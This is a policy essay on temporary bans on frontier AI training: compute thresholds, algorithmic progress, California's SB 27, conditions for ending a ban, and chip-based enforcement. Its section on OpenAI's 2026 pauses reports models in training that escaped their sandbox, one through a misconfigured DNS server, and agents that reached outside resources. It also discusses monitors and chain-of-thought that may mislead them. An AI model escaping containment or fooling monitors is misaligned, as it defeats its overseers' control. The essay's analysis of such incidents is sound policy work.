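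Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, makes the threshold harder to choose. Suppose a student model with 8 billion parameters learns from 1 trillion tokens generated by a teacher with 400 billion. Training the student takes only 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Adding the compute used to generate the tokens brings the total to 8.5 × 10^23, and adding the teacher's own training, on 15 trillion tokens, brings it to 3.7 × 10^25. If the law ignores the teacher, a company can pass on much of a large model's ability in small models that no threshold would cover. But counting all of the teacher's compute would ban thousands of small, inexpensive models because of where their training data came from.

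The middle option, counting the compute used to generate the data but not the compute used to train the teacher model, is the most workable because a developer who buys the data can ask the seller for the figure. But if a ban exempts finished models, companies could keep distilling from them. Legislators would do better to close that gap by regulating how companies use those models than by broadening the definition of training compute.

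An abandoned run adds nothing to the final model unless the developer later restarts from its saved weights or trains on text that the failed model wrote, in which case the compute should count. Researchers also run thousands of small experiments, and what they learn goes into every later model, so nobody can sensibly assign an experiment's compute to one training run. A legislature that wants to restrict experiments has to limit the company's total research compute.

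### Thresholds in force and proposed

| Threshold (FLOP) | Measure | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Miotti and Wasil's treaty draft, 2023 | Ban on training, possession and use |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, in force | Extra safety duties |
| 10^25 | Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | Temporary ban |
| 10^25 | California's AB 1, proposed in 2026 | Stricter version of the SB 53 duties |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53, in force | Transparency duties |
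| 10^26 | US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Duty to report |
| 10^26 and a cost of $100 million | California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Safety duties |

The strictest measures have the lowest thresholds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft international agreement would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, and the Gladstone plan's example ban began at 10^25. Laws that only require companies to disclose information have higher thresholds. California's SB 53, which an analysis for the State Assembly called "very light-touch", applies to models that take an extraordinary amount of computing power. The ban proposals start low to leave a margin of safety, even though a mistaken ban can end a project, while a mistaken duty to publish a safety plan is only a small burden on a company.

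The European threshold is also flexible. A model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it does not, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold that do. The revoked American order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a biology model can be dangerous with much less training compute than a chatbot. A criminal ban could adopt separate thresholds more easily than case-by-case decisions, since people need to know in advance what is illegal.

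By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large models, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. It estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released that February, used several times 10^26. More models exceed 10^25 and 10^26 now, but outsiders cannot give an exact count for late 2026 because most leading developers do not publish their training compute. Many more models exceed 10^24, including DeepSeek-V3 and the 70-billion-parameter example. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would therefore apply to many developers far from the frontier, while a ban at 10^26 might miss capable models that were trained efficiently.

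California may soon lower its compute threshold. thezvi summarised AB 1, introduced in December 2026, as SB 53 with actual enforcement, evaluators placed inside the companies and a threshold of 10^25. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates SB 53's enactment to 29 September 2025, so if AB 1 passes, the state will have cut its threshold to a tenth in little more than a year.

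### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Algorithmic progress raises what Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If methods become eight times as efficient, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is as capable as one that would previously have needed 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared 231 language models and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which means it falls to about one eighth in two years. Under a ban at 10^25 FLOP, the 70-billion-parameter model is legal from the start, at 6.3 × 10^24. At this rate, about five months into the ban, its developer could use the same amount of compute to match the performance that required 10^25 FLOP when the ban began.

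The eight-month figure is uncertain, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months, and most later estimates are faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with two others. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that efficiency improves about threefold a year, after separating out falling hardware prices, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold. These figures cover different things, so their closeness is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, from May 2025, argued that the total is about 4.5-fold a year once reinforcement learning and other later training are included.

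An experiment found a much slower rate of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Over those six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

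| Estimate | Gain a year | Compute needed after two years for what took 10^25 FLOP | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9× | 2.8 × 10^24 | 44 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2.8× | 1.3 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 3× | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| Amodei, 2025 | 4× | 6 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| *What's going on with AI progress and trends* | 4.5× | 5 × 10^23 | 18 months |

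Patel and Han's models used at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the compute that a ban at 10^25 would allow. That may explain part of the difference, because some improvements help only in large runs. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a design saves almost no compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If many improvements are like this, a ban would slow algorithmic progress too, since developers could not use the gains that appear only above the threshold. The estimates in the table come from years when training runs were growing quickly, so they may overstate how fast a threshold would weaken under a ban.

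A ban also gives developers a stronger reason to look for ways to train with less compute. If they cannot make their runs larger, better methods are the main way left to improve their models, and they can use the chips that would have gone into a bigger run for experiments. A company with a million H100s could complete a run of just under 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours. If the threshold applies to each run separately, the company could legally do more than 1,200 of these runs in a year and keep the best model.

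### Faster gains in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI released evidence that progress may have sped up. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower loss means better prediction. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts the speed-up at about four- to tenfold, depending on how one fits the trend.

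Loss falls when developers use more compute as well as when they use better methods, and the published curve does not separate the two effects. The curve therefore does not establish that the halving time has dropped from eight months to about one.

The jump may also be a one-off. Commenting on METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president had described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, the company fixed its pretraining, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used computing power it already had. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and notes that OpenAI used only a small amount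 of test data. Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

Broader measures of ability also showed no break at the same time. METR's researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that this can raise test scores while loss hardly moves. OpenAI's history fits that explanation. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase observed that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Nearly all the progress came from training after pretraining and from reasoning.

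Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A law that counted only pretraining compute would have missed most of these gains.

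Even a law that counts all training compute misses the compute used to run a model. The 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If it reasons for a million tokens first, it needs about a thousand times as much and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. A government could limit this compute only by regulating how people run models, which would affect every customer as well as a handful of developers.

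### Revising the threshold

Several laws provide for updating their thresholds. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure as methods and hardware improve. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to act on them. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, committee amendments to SB 1047 went further and would have let a new state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

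An agency with the power to change a ban's threshold can respond to evidence like METR's within months. Legislators who distrust agencies could instead write a schedule into the statute, for example by halving the threshold every eight months. The threshold would fall from 10^25 FLOP in January 2027 to 1.3 × 10^24 in January 2029 and 1.6 × 10^23 in January 2031. The estimates of progress disagree too much for anyone to know whether eight months is right.

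Lowering the threshold also extends the ban to more people. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 9,600 H100 chips for a month, which few organisations can afford. By 2031, under this schedule, the forbidden run would take 150 chips for a month, which many start-ups and some universities could afford. The government would then have to monitor a large part of the research world instead of a few companies. Keeping the threshold fixed would let AI ability rise. A compute threshold can therefore limit ability for some years but cannot hold it at a chosen level indefinitely.

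A lower starting threshold provides more of those years. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. Under a ban at 10^26, methods would have to become ten times as efficient before anyone could train it legally, which would take 27 months on Epoch AI's estimate and 18 months at 4.5-fold a year. Under a ban at 10^25, those waits grow to 53 and 37 months, but the ban would also cover models like those people already use. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would actually take. If it is less than legislators suppose, even a ban that looks strict could come too late.

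A separate, lower limit on training after pretraining makes sense because reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability for its compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft sets this limit at 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training as a whole. In the example above, reinforcement learning took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third as much as pretraining and 22 times that limit. But developers can mix task-solving into pretraining, and a separate limit would encourage them to do so. A law also needs a cap on total training compute, so that any compute they move into pretraining still counts toward a limit.

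### Cost and capability as alternatives

Some legislators have added a cost test to the compute threshold. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The AI Kill Switch Act also has a cost test. Such tests protect small developers, and accountants already know how to check spending.

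A cost threshold weakens as computing power gets cheaper. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the price halves, the same money buys 1.4 × 10^26. Better methods loosen the threshold further by letting developers build more capable models with the same compute. If a law covers only models that exceed both a compute and a cost threshold, as SB 1047 proposed, cheaper hardware can exempt models that the compute threshold alone would have covered. A cost threshold is better suited to a law meant to spare small companies than to a ban meant to limit what models can do.

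Capability tests would address the danger directly, but they can be run only after training and are becoming less informative. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Companies can also train for a known test. Lifland and colleagues proposed using an index of many tests, some of them private, to adjust limits on compute over time. This is a better use of capability tests than writing a pass mark into a criminal statute.

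Pachocki's proposal to limit loss falls between limiting compute and limiting capability. A loss limit would remain effective as pretraining methods improve, because a more efficient run reaches the limit with less compute. A METR employee, speaking personally, called it "directionally much better than just compute" for that reason. However, Anthropic's chief science officer warned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan thought that a loss limit would encourage laboratories to do more of it, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. A compute ban that counted only pretraining would create the same incentives.

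### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, SB 27, in California. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill limits how much of a company's computing power can go into building better models, and when the company can use a new model for that work. It does not forbid any training run, whatever its size.

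*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would begin on 1 April 2027. They would apply to any "very large frontier developer", defined as a company that has spent more than $1 billion, including salaries, on frontier research in the past twelve months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the bill is aimed at five laboratories.

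- **A cap on research compute.** The company could spend only a set percentage of its compute on frontier research, including training, experiments and the running of AI agents.
- **A delay on internal use.** For a set period after last changing a frontier model's weights, the company could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research.

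The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the delay blank, so nobody can yet tell how strict it would be.

From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of development in other ways and require a minimum share of compute for safety. It would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News. Before acting, the office would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. California would give an emergency agency ongoing responsibility for setting limits before any incident occurs.

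The cap on research counts all experiments and failed runs without having to assign them to a model, and it also covers reinforcement learning. But because the cap is a percentage, it does not limit the total computing power used for research. Under a 30 per cent cap, a company with a million chips could use 300,000 of them for research, or 600,000 if it bought another million. The delay on internal use may matter more once AI systems do most of the research, since it keeps the newest model from immediately helping to build the next one.

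Lifland and colleagues are enthusiastic about the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it, so their criticisms are more informative than their praise. They worry most that models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP are exempt from both limits. They think methods are improving so fast that a new model just under the threshold could outperform the older, larger ones that the delay would allow. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

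This worry is justified only if progress is very fast. Suppose the delay is nine months, as the same group suggested in August. At 4.5-fold a year, methods would become about three times as efficient during the delay, so a new model just under the threshold would match an older one trained with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. To match an older model trained with 10^26 FLOP, methods would have to become ten times as efficient in nine months, a rate of more than twentyfold a year. That is far above the estimates from 2024 and 2025. But those estimates predate the acceleration that METR analysed, and the exemption gives companies a reason to build this kind of small, efficient model.

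Enforcement is a more immediate weakness. Companies would have to report every month how they divide their compute, but according to Lifland and colleagues, independent checks would not begin until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit before then. Each developer could also choose how to measure its operations, so it could pick the method that gave the lowest share for research. Fines could reach the greater of $1 million or a percentage of global revenue per violation per day, but that percentage is also blank.

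thezvi endorsed the bill while admitting that a year earlier the risk of poor or overly aggressive implementation would have been too great. Some OpenAI employees also welcomed it, although one who posts as Roon had mixed feelings about capping compute as a fraction.

The legislature will have less than three months before the proposed start, since it begins work in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Other bills in the package go further. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, and thezvi identifies SB 11 as an outright moratorium. Congress could also block these efforts. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the draft Great American AI Act would, for three years after enactment, override state laws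 that specifically regulate AI model development.

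## Setting how long the ban lasts and what ends it

A training ban is temporary only if the law says how it can end. Legislators can set an end date, allow extensions, raise the compute threshold as evidence of safety comes in, or keep the ban until someone shows that the forbidden training is safe. Their choice also determines who has to produce evidence and what happens when there is too little.

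### Four kinds of temporary ban

| Form | Who decides when it ends | What they need to see | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The legislature, when it passes the law | Nothing | The ban ends |
| Renewable term | The legislature or an agency, at each deadline | Reasons to continue | The ban ends unless a majority extends it |
| Moving threshold | An agency, or developers acting together | Evidence that safeguards work at the next level | The threshold stays where it is |
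| Open-ended halt | An agency, possibly an international one | Proof of safety | The ban continues |

The best-known request for a fixed term is the six-month pause proposed in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, which has 31,810 signatures. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

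A fixed term lets developers plan ahead and prevents officials from prolonging the ban. But the letter included no rule for what should happen after six months if the experts had not agreed on anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declined to sign. He wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none but that the letter was "asking for too little", because nobody can calculate in advance which step towards smarter-than-human AI will be the critical one.

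A renewable term makes legislators revisit a ban, but it doesn't require them to gather evidence first. In 1998 Congress passed a three-year moratorium on taxing internet access, extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. Congress let its ten-year ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004. Neither law tied renewal to evidence. An extension passed as a statute would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). If an agency voted on extensions instead, officials could prolong a criminal prohibition that the legislature had meant to end.

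Gladstone's plan let an agency raise or lower the threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for common limits that would also change, as confidence in safety improved. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass that check.

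Unlike a fixed end date, a moving threshold gives developers a reason to work on safety, because better evidence lets them train larger models sooner. Lifland and colleagues argue that their cap on risk would create this incentive, since companies would gain by jointly adopting safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient.

PauseAI wants an open-ended halt that would lift for a powerful general system only if its safety "can be guaranteed". The 2025 statement on superintelligence, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, would keep its prohibition until there was public support and a scientific consensus on safety. The pause in the Sanders bill is also open-ended, but its end depends only on a new department being ready, so it could end without anyone having shown that a larger model would be safe.

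### Conditions for lifting the ban

A condition for ending the ban is of little use unless an assessor could find that a developer had failed it. The Future of Life Institute's letter called for protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Juries apply that standard to past acts, but a regulator would have to predict how an unbuilt model would behave. In a footnote, the letter cites as precedent the OECD's AI principles, under which systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That is a much weaker standard, which airliners meet even though some crash.

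The guarantee PauseAI wants is even stricter, and no engineer could honestly give it. Scientific consensus is easier to test if a statute names the people whose agreement counts. For example, the statute could require two-thirds of a standing panel to agree, and treat a legislative vote as the sign of public support.

Another possible condition is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear regulators already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It concedes that these documents are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or power stations, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

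OpenAI found a fault in its own safety case within eight days of a model in training reaching the internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the safety case assumed that the model had no access to the live internet and that monitors would catch it if it got through. The first assumption was false, but an assessor who had only read the document could easily have approved it. A law that relies on safety cases should therefore also require tests.

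Tests can put an upper bound on how often a model would break out of a sealed environment. If 300 independent attempts all fail, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 per cent. After 3,000 straight failures, the bound falls to about 0.1 per cent, which would still allow up to 1,000 escapes in a million attempts. The bound holds only for the model and the kinds of attack tested, so it does not cover the more capable future models that are the reason for the ban.

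Monitoring is hard to certify too. Some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, some of it by Anthropic scientists, in which this reasoning did not always reflect the model's real motivations. A model could therefore pass a monitoring test even though the reasoning the monitors read was misleading.

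Evidence will often be unclear. If the ban ends by default when officials are unsure, developers gain by withholding data, but if it continues, opponents of AI gain by raising doubts. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, which is an argument for stopping while unsure. Continuing the ban by default is also practical, because developers hold most of the evidence and can clear up the doubt. In return, they would need some protection, such as a deadline for the regulator to answer applications and give reasons.

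### The jump after a ban

AI capabilities might jump when a ban ends, because hardware and methods can keep improving while it lasts. Suppose a two-year ban forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and the largest run before it used 10^26. If usable hardware doubles each year, developers can perform four times as many operations in a run when the ban ends. If methods also become eight times as efficient over the two years, which is Epoch AI's 2024 rate, the first run afterwards can be about 32 times larger in effect (4 × 8) than the largest run before the ban.

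| Training run | Actual FLOP | Effective compute, by the methods in use when the ban began |
|---|---|---|
| Largest before the ban | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Largest legal run at the end of the ban | 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| First unrestricted run afterwards | 4 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^27 |

A stricter threshold leads to a larger jump in compute when the ban ends. For two years, nobody could legally train a model with as much effective compute as the best one from before the ban. Once the ban ended, a model with 32 times as much as that earlier model could arrive within months. It would have 40 times the effective compute of the largest legal run, and the whole increase would come from the size of the run, since both runs would use the same methods. With a threshold of 10^26, the jump would be only fourfold, because developers would have been applying better methods to full-sized models throughout the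 ban.

The size of the jump depends on uncertain rates. If methods improve 1.9-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's experiment, the first training run after the ban would effectively be about 14 times larger. At 4.5-fold a year, it would be about 81 times larger. A ban might also slow hardware growth, because companies that cannot train larger models have less reason to buy chips, although they would still need chips to serve customers.

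One remedy is to limit hardware too. If the amount of usable hardware stayed constant, the first run after the ban would be eight times larger in effect than the last one before it. PauseAI would also limit advances in chips and the publication of more efficient training methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would restrict AI research as well as large training runs. Scher, who worked on the draft, reasons that progress comes from both computing power and algorithms, so it would continue if governments restricted only one. But Scher admits that verifying a research ban "looks pretty hard". Chips are easier to track, but limiting them would also restrict services unrelated to training.

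A legislature could instead raise the threshold in steps. In the example, it could allow runs four times as large when the two years end, and four times as large again every six months. The threshold would rise to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, then 1.6 × 10^26, 6.4 × 10^26 and 2.6 × 10^27. By the last step, 18 months after the ban, hardware would allow runs of only about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold would no longer limit anyone. Each new model would have at most about seven times the effective compute of the one before, and assessors would have six months to study it. Steps would extend the restrictions by a year and a half, but of the available remedies they address the sudden jump most directly.

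Supporters of a ban can also accept the jump. Without a ban, hardware and methods would probably have improved at least as fast, so developers would have reached the same level by the same date or earlier. But they would have built intermediate models on the way, and people would have learned from the accidents those models caused, as they did from the Hugging Face break-in. Accepting the jump makes sense only if people would learn more from two years of safety research than from the models the ban prevented.

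### A precedent from virus research

The Future of Life Institute's letter lists gain-of-function research among the technologies on which society has already "hit pause". These experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. On 17 October 2014, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS that might make the viruses deadlier or more contagious. The pause had no end date and would last until the government adopted a new policy on the research. It stopped 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten of them.

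The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity led the review, and a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, assessed the risks. Gryphon lacked the data on laboratory workers' error rates that it needed to calculate the absolute risk of a pandemic, so it mostly compared the modified viruses with ordinary strains. The board reported in May 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried risks serious enough to need extra oversight, and that existing rules covered those studies incompletely. It also concluded that the government should not fund some studies because their benefits could not justify the risks.

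The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the National Institutes of Health lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing risky proposals. The pause had lasted 38 months. The board took the first 19 to reach its conclusions, and officials took the other 19 to turn them into a working policy.

People used the time mainly to write rules, but the rules did not end the dispute. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a replacement policy.

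Washington was paying for the virus research, so it could stop the work by withholding money, and it had only a few projects to consider. It can't stop AI training that way, because private companies pay for it. Washington could also take its time over the virus research, because virologists did not come back after three years with several times as much equipment and much more efficient methods. AI developers might, and a long ban could then end in a sudden jump in capability.

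### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses show how a developer uses a halt when it has a specific fault to fix. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so because of the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence that its coming Astra model might reach "Critical", a danger level for hacking ability in the company's own safety framework.

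During the pause, engineers built stronger barriers around programs that run code written by models, and cut more of that work off from the internet. They also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as the company's Sol model use tools. OpenAI expected staff to pause the work if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The monitoring took up roughly 20 per cent of the computing power it covered. When the two weeks ended, many Astra tasks had not resumed, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

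These changes did not prevent the next escape. On 20 September, a research model working on a search task found a misconfigured server for DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to reach an outside chatbot. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that monitors detected this in under 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that human reviewers received the alert three minutes after the monitors raised it. Detection was much faster than in July, when the company needed nearly two weeks to discover a breach, but stopping the run still took far longer than the 30 minutes in the August procedure.

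OpenAI stopped the affected run, then widened the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. IANS reported that the company set itself two conditions for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company's own agents did much of this testing. They found further flaws, which engineers fixed, and in some cases used internal services to reach outside resources.

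Work resumed on 1 October. All reinforcement learning of frontier models now uses a stored copy of the web, and the criteria for authorising new training include continuous security testing. 北京商报 reported that OpenAI would not restart the affected run and would begin a new one with more alignment training. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company also required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before release. OpenAI had also built a central system for halting jobs.

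The two pauses are good evidence that a large developer can halt frontier training at short notice while still selling its existing products, and can find faults it would otherwise have missed. They are also evidence against a very short fixed term, because the August repairs left a gap that a model found within about five weeks.

These pauses are poor evidence about a two-year ban. At the rates in the earlier example, 11 days of better hardware and methods add only about 5 per cent to effective compute, so the pauses did not test the jump that would build up during a long ban. OpenAI also set its own conditions and decided whether it had met them. A legal ban would need someone outside the company to decide, and researchers would have to work on questions much harder than a misconfigured server. The pauses also did not cover the whole industry. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20%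 compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down, although 北京商报 reported that Anthropic paused non-essential training after its own incidents and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work.

### Lapsing too early and never ending

A temporary ban can lapse before anyone has learned enough to make larger models safer. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would probably have ended too soon. Its signatories wanted governments to use the pause to speed up work on new regulators, audits and certification, liability for harm, and shared safety protocols, but the biosecurity board took more than three times as long as the proposed pause to complete a single review.

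Signs of trouble appear well before the end date. The regulator may have published no test by the middle of the term, or left its research money unspent. Developers may be reserving computing power for large training runs in the week after the ban expires. If legislators begin to discuss an extension only in the last month, they will be voting without evidence.

The opposite failure is a ban that becomes permanent through neglect, without anyone deciding that it should. Officials have an incentive to let this happen, because the public would blame a regulator who lifted the ban shortly before a disaster, but few people would notice a medicine that arrived five years late. PauseAI accepts a permanent halt if safety turns out to be impossible, but that is a consistent position and a deliberate choice.

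A temporary ban may be becoming permanent if developers submit evidence and get no decision, or if the regulator adds a requirement each time somebody meets the old ones. Another sign is that exemptions multiply while the general rule stays in place, as happened during the gain-of-function pause, when almost half of the paused virus projects were exempted. Reviewers may also finish their work without anyone having a duty to act on it, as happened in the second half of that pause.

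A law can guard against both failures by combining the forms. It might set a two-year term and require the regulator to publish its tests within six months. Independent assessors would report after 18 months, and the regulator would have 60 days to respond. If developers had passed, the threshold would rise in steps. If they had failed or the evidence was unclear, the regulator could extend the ban once, for a year, with published reasons. Any further extension would need a new law. Opponents could end the ban by blocking that law, so legislators who fear an early lapse more than a permanent ban might allow the regulator two or three extensions.

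## Enforcing the ban at home and abroad

Nearly every plan for enforcing a training ban starts with the hardware, because the chips that train a model are much harder to hide than the model itself. A finished model fits on a few hard drives, and inspectors cannot tell from the file how much compute its developer used. Ten thousand H100s can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month, but they draw about 10 megawatts continuously and need a building with heavy cooling equipment.

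Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis for the Existential Risk Observatory, points out that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If these five companies cooperated, officials could count nearly every new AI chip as it left the factory. The main exception is China's chip industry, which is still small but already makes some notable AI chips.

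Officials would find it harder to account for the chips already sold. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only about 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for the largest sites and used public sources, so a government with legal powers should do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

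### From a chip register to penalties

Enforcement at home could begin with a register in which anyone who owned more than a set number of chips would declare their quantity, locations and serial numbers. Chipmakers would report their sales, and officials would compare the two lists. If manufacturers reported selling a million chips and owners declared 940,000, officials would have 60,000 to look for, enough to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about five days.

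Many developers rent chips instead of buying them, so cloud companies would have to report large customers, much as banks report large transactions. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its rated speed needs about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 operations. A law could require a report on any customer who bought a million chip-hours in a year. The reports would have to go to a single office, because a customer could otherwise stay under the limit by splitting the purchase among eight or ten providers.

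Developers would also declare large training runs in advance, including legal ones. A declaration would give the planned compute, the site and the dates, and inspectors could check it against the site's electricity use and the chips' logs. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares this with income tax, which employers withhold before paying wages and auditors check afterwards. One author is from PauseAI.

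Some American industries already have permanent federal inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at every commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses cannot operate unless federal inspection staff are on site. Lifland and colleagues would instead use independent auditors with extensive access inside the AI companies. These auditors could also see whether a company was training a new model on chips it had declared for serving customers, which an inspector stationed at the entrance could not.

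Some of the monitoring could eventually be built into chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that stop after a fixed number of operations, and chips that run only with a valid digital licence, so that a regulator could halt them by not renewing it. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement cites an estimate that versions able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. A two-year ban passed now would therefore depend on inspectors and records for most or all of its term. Inspectors could sooner take the cruder step of requiring slower cables in data centres that only serve customers, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does.

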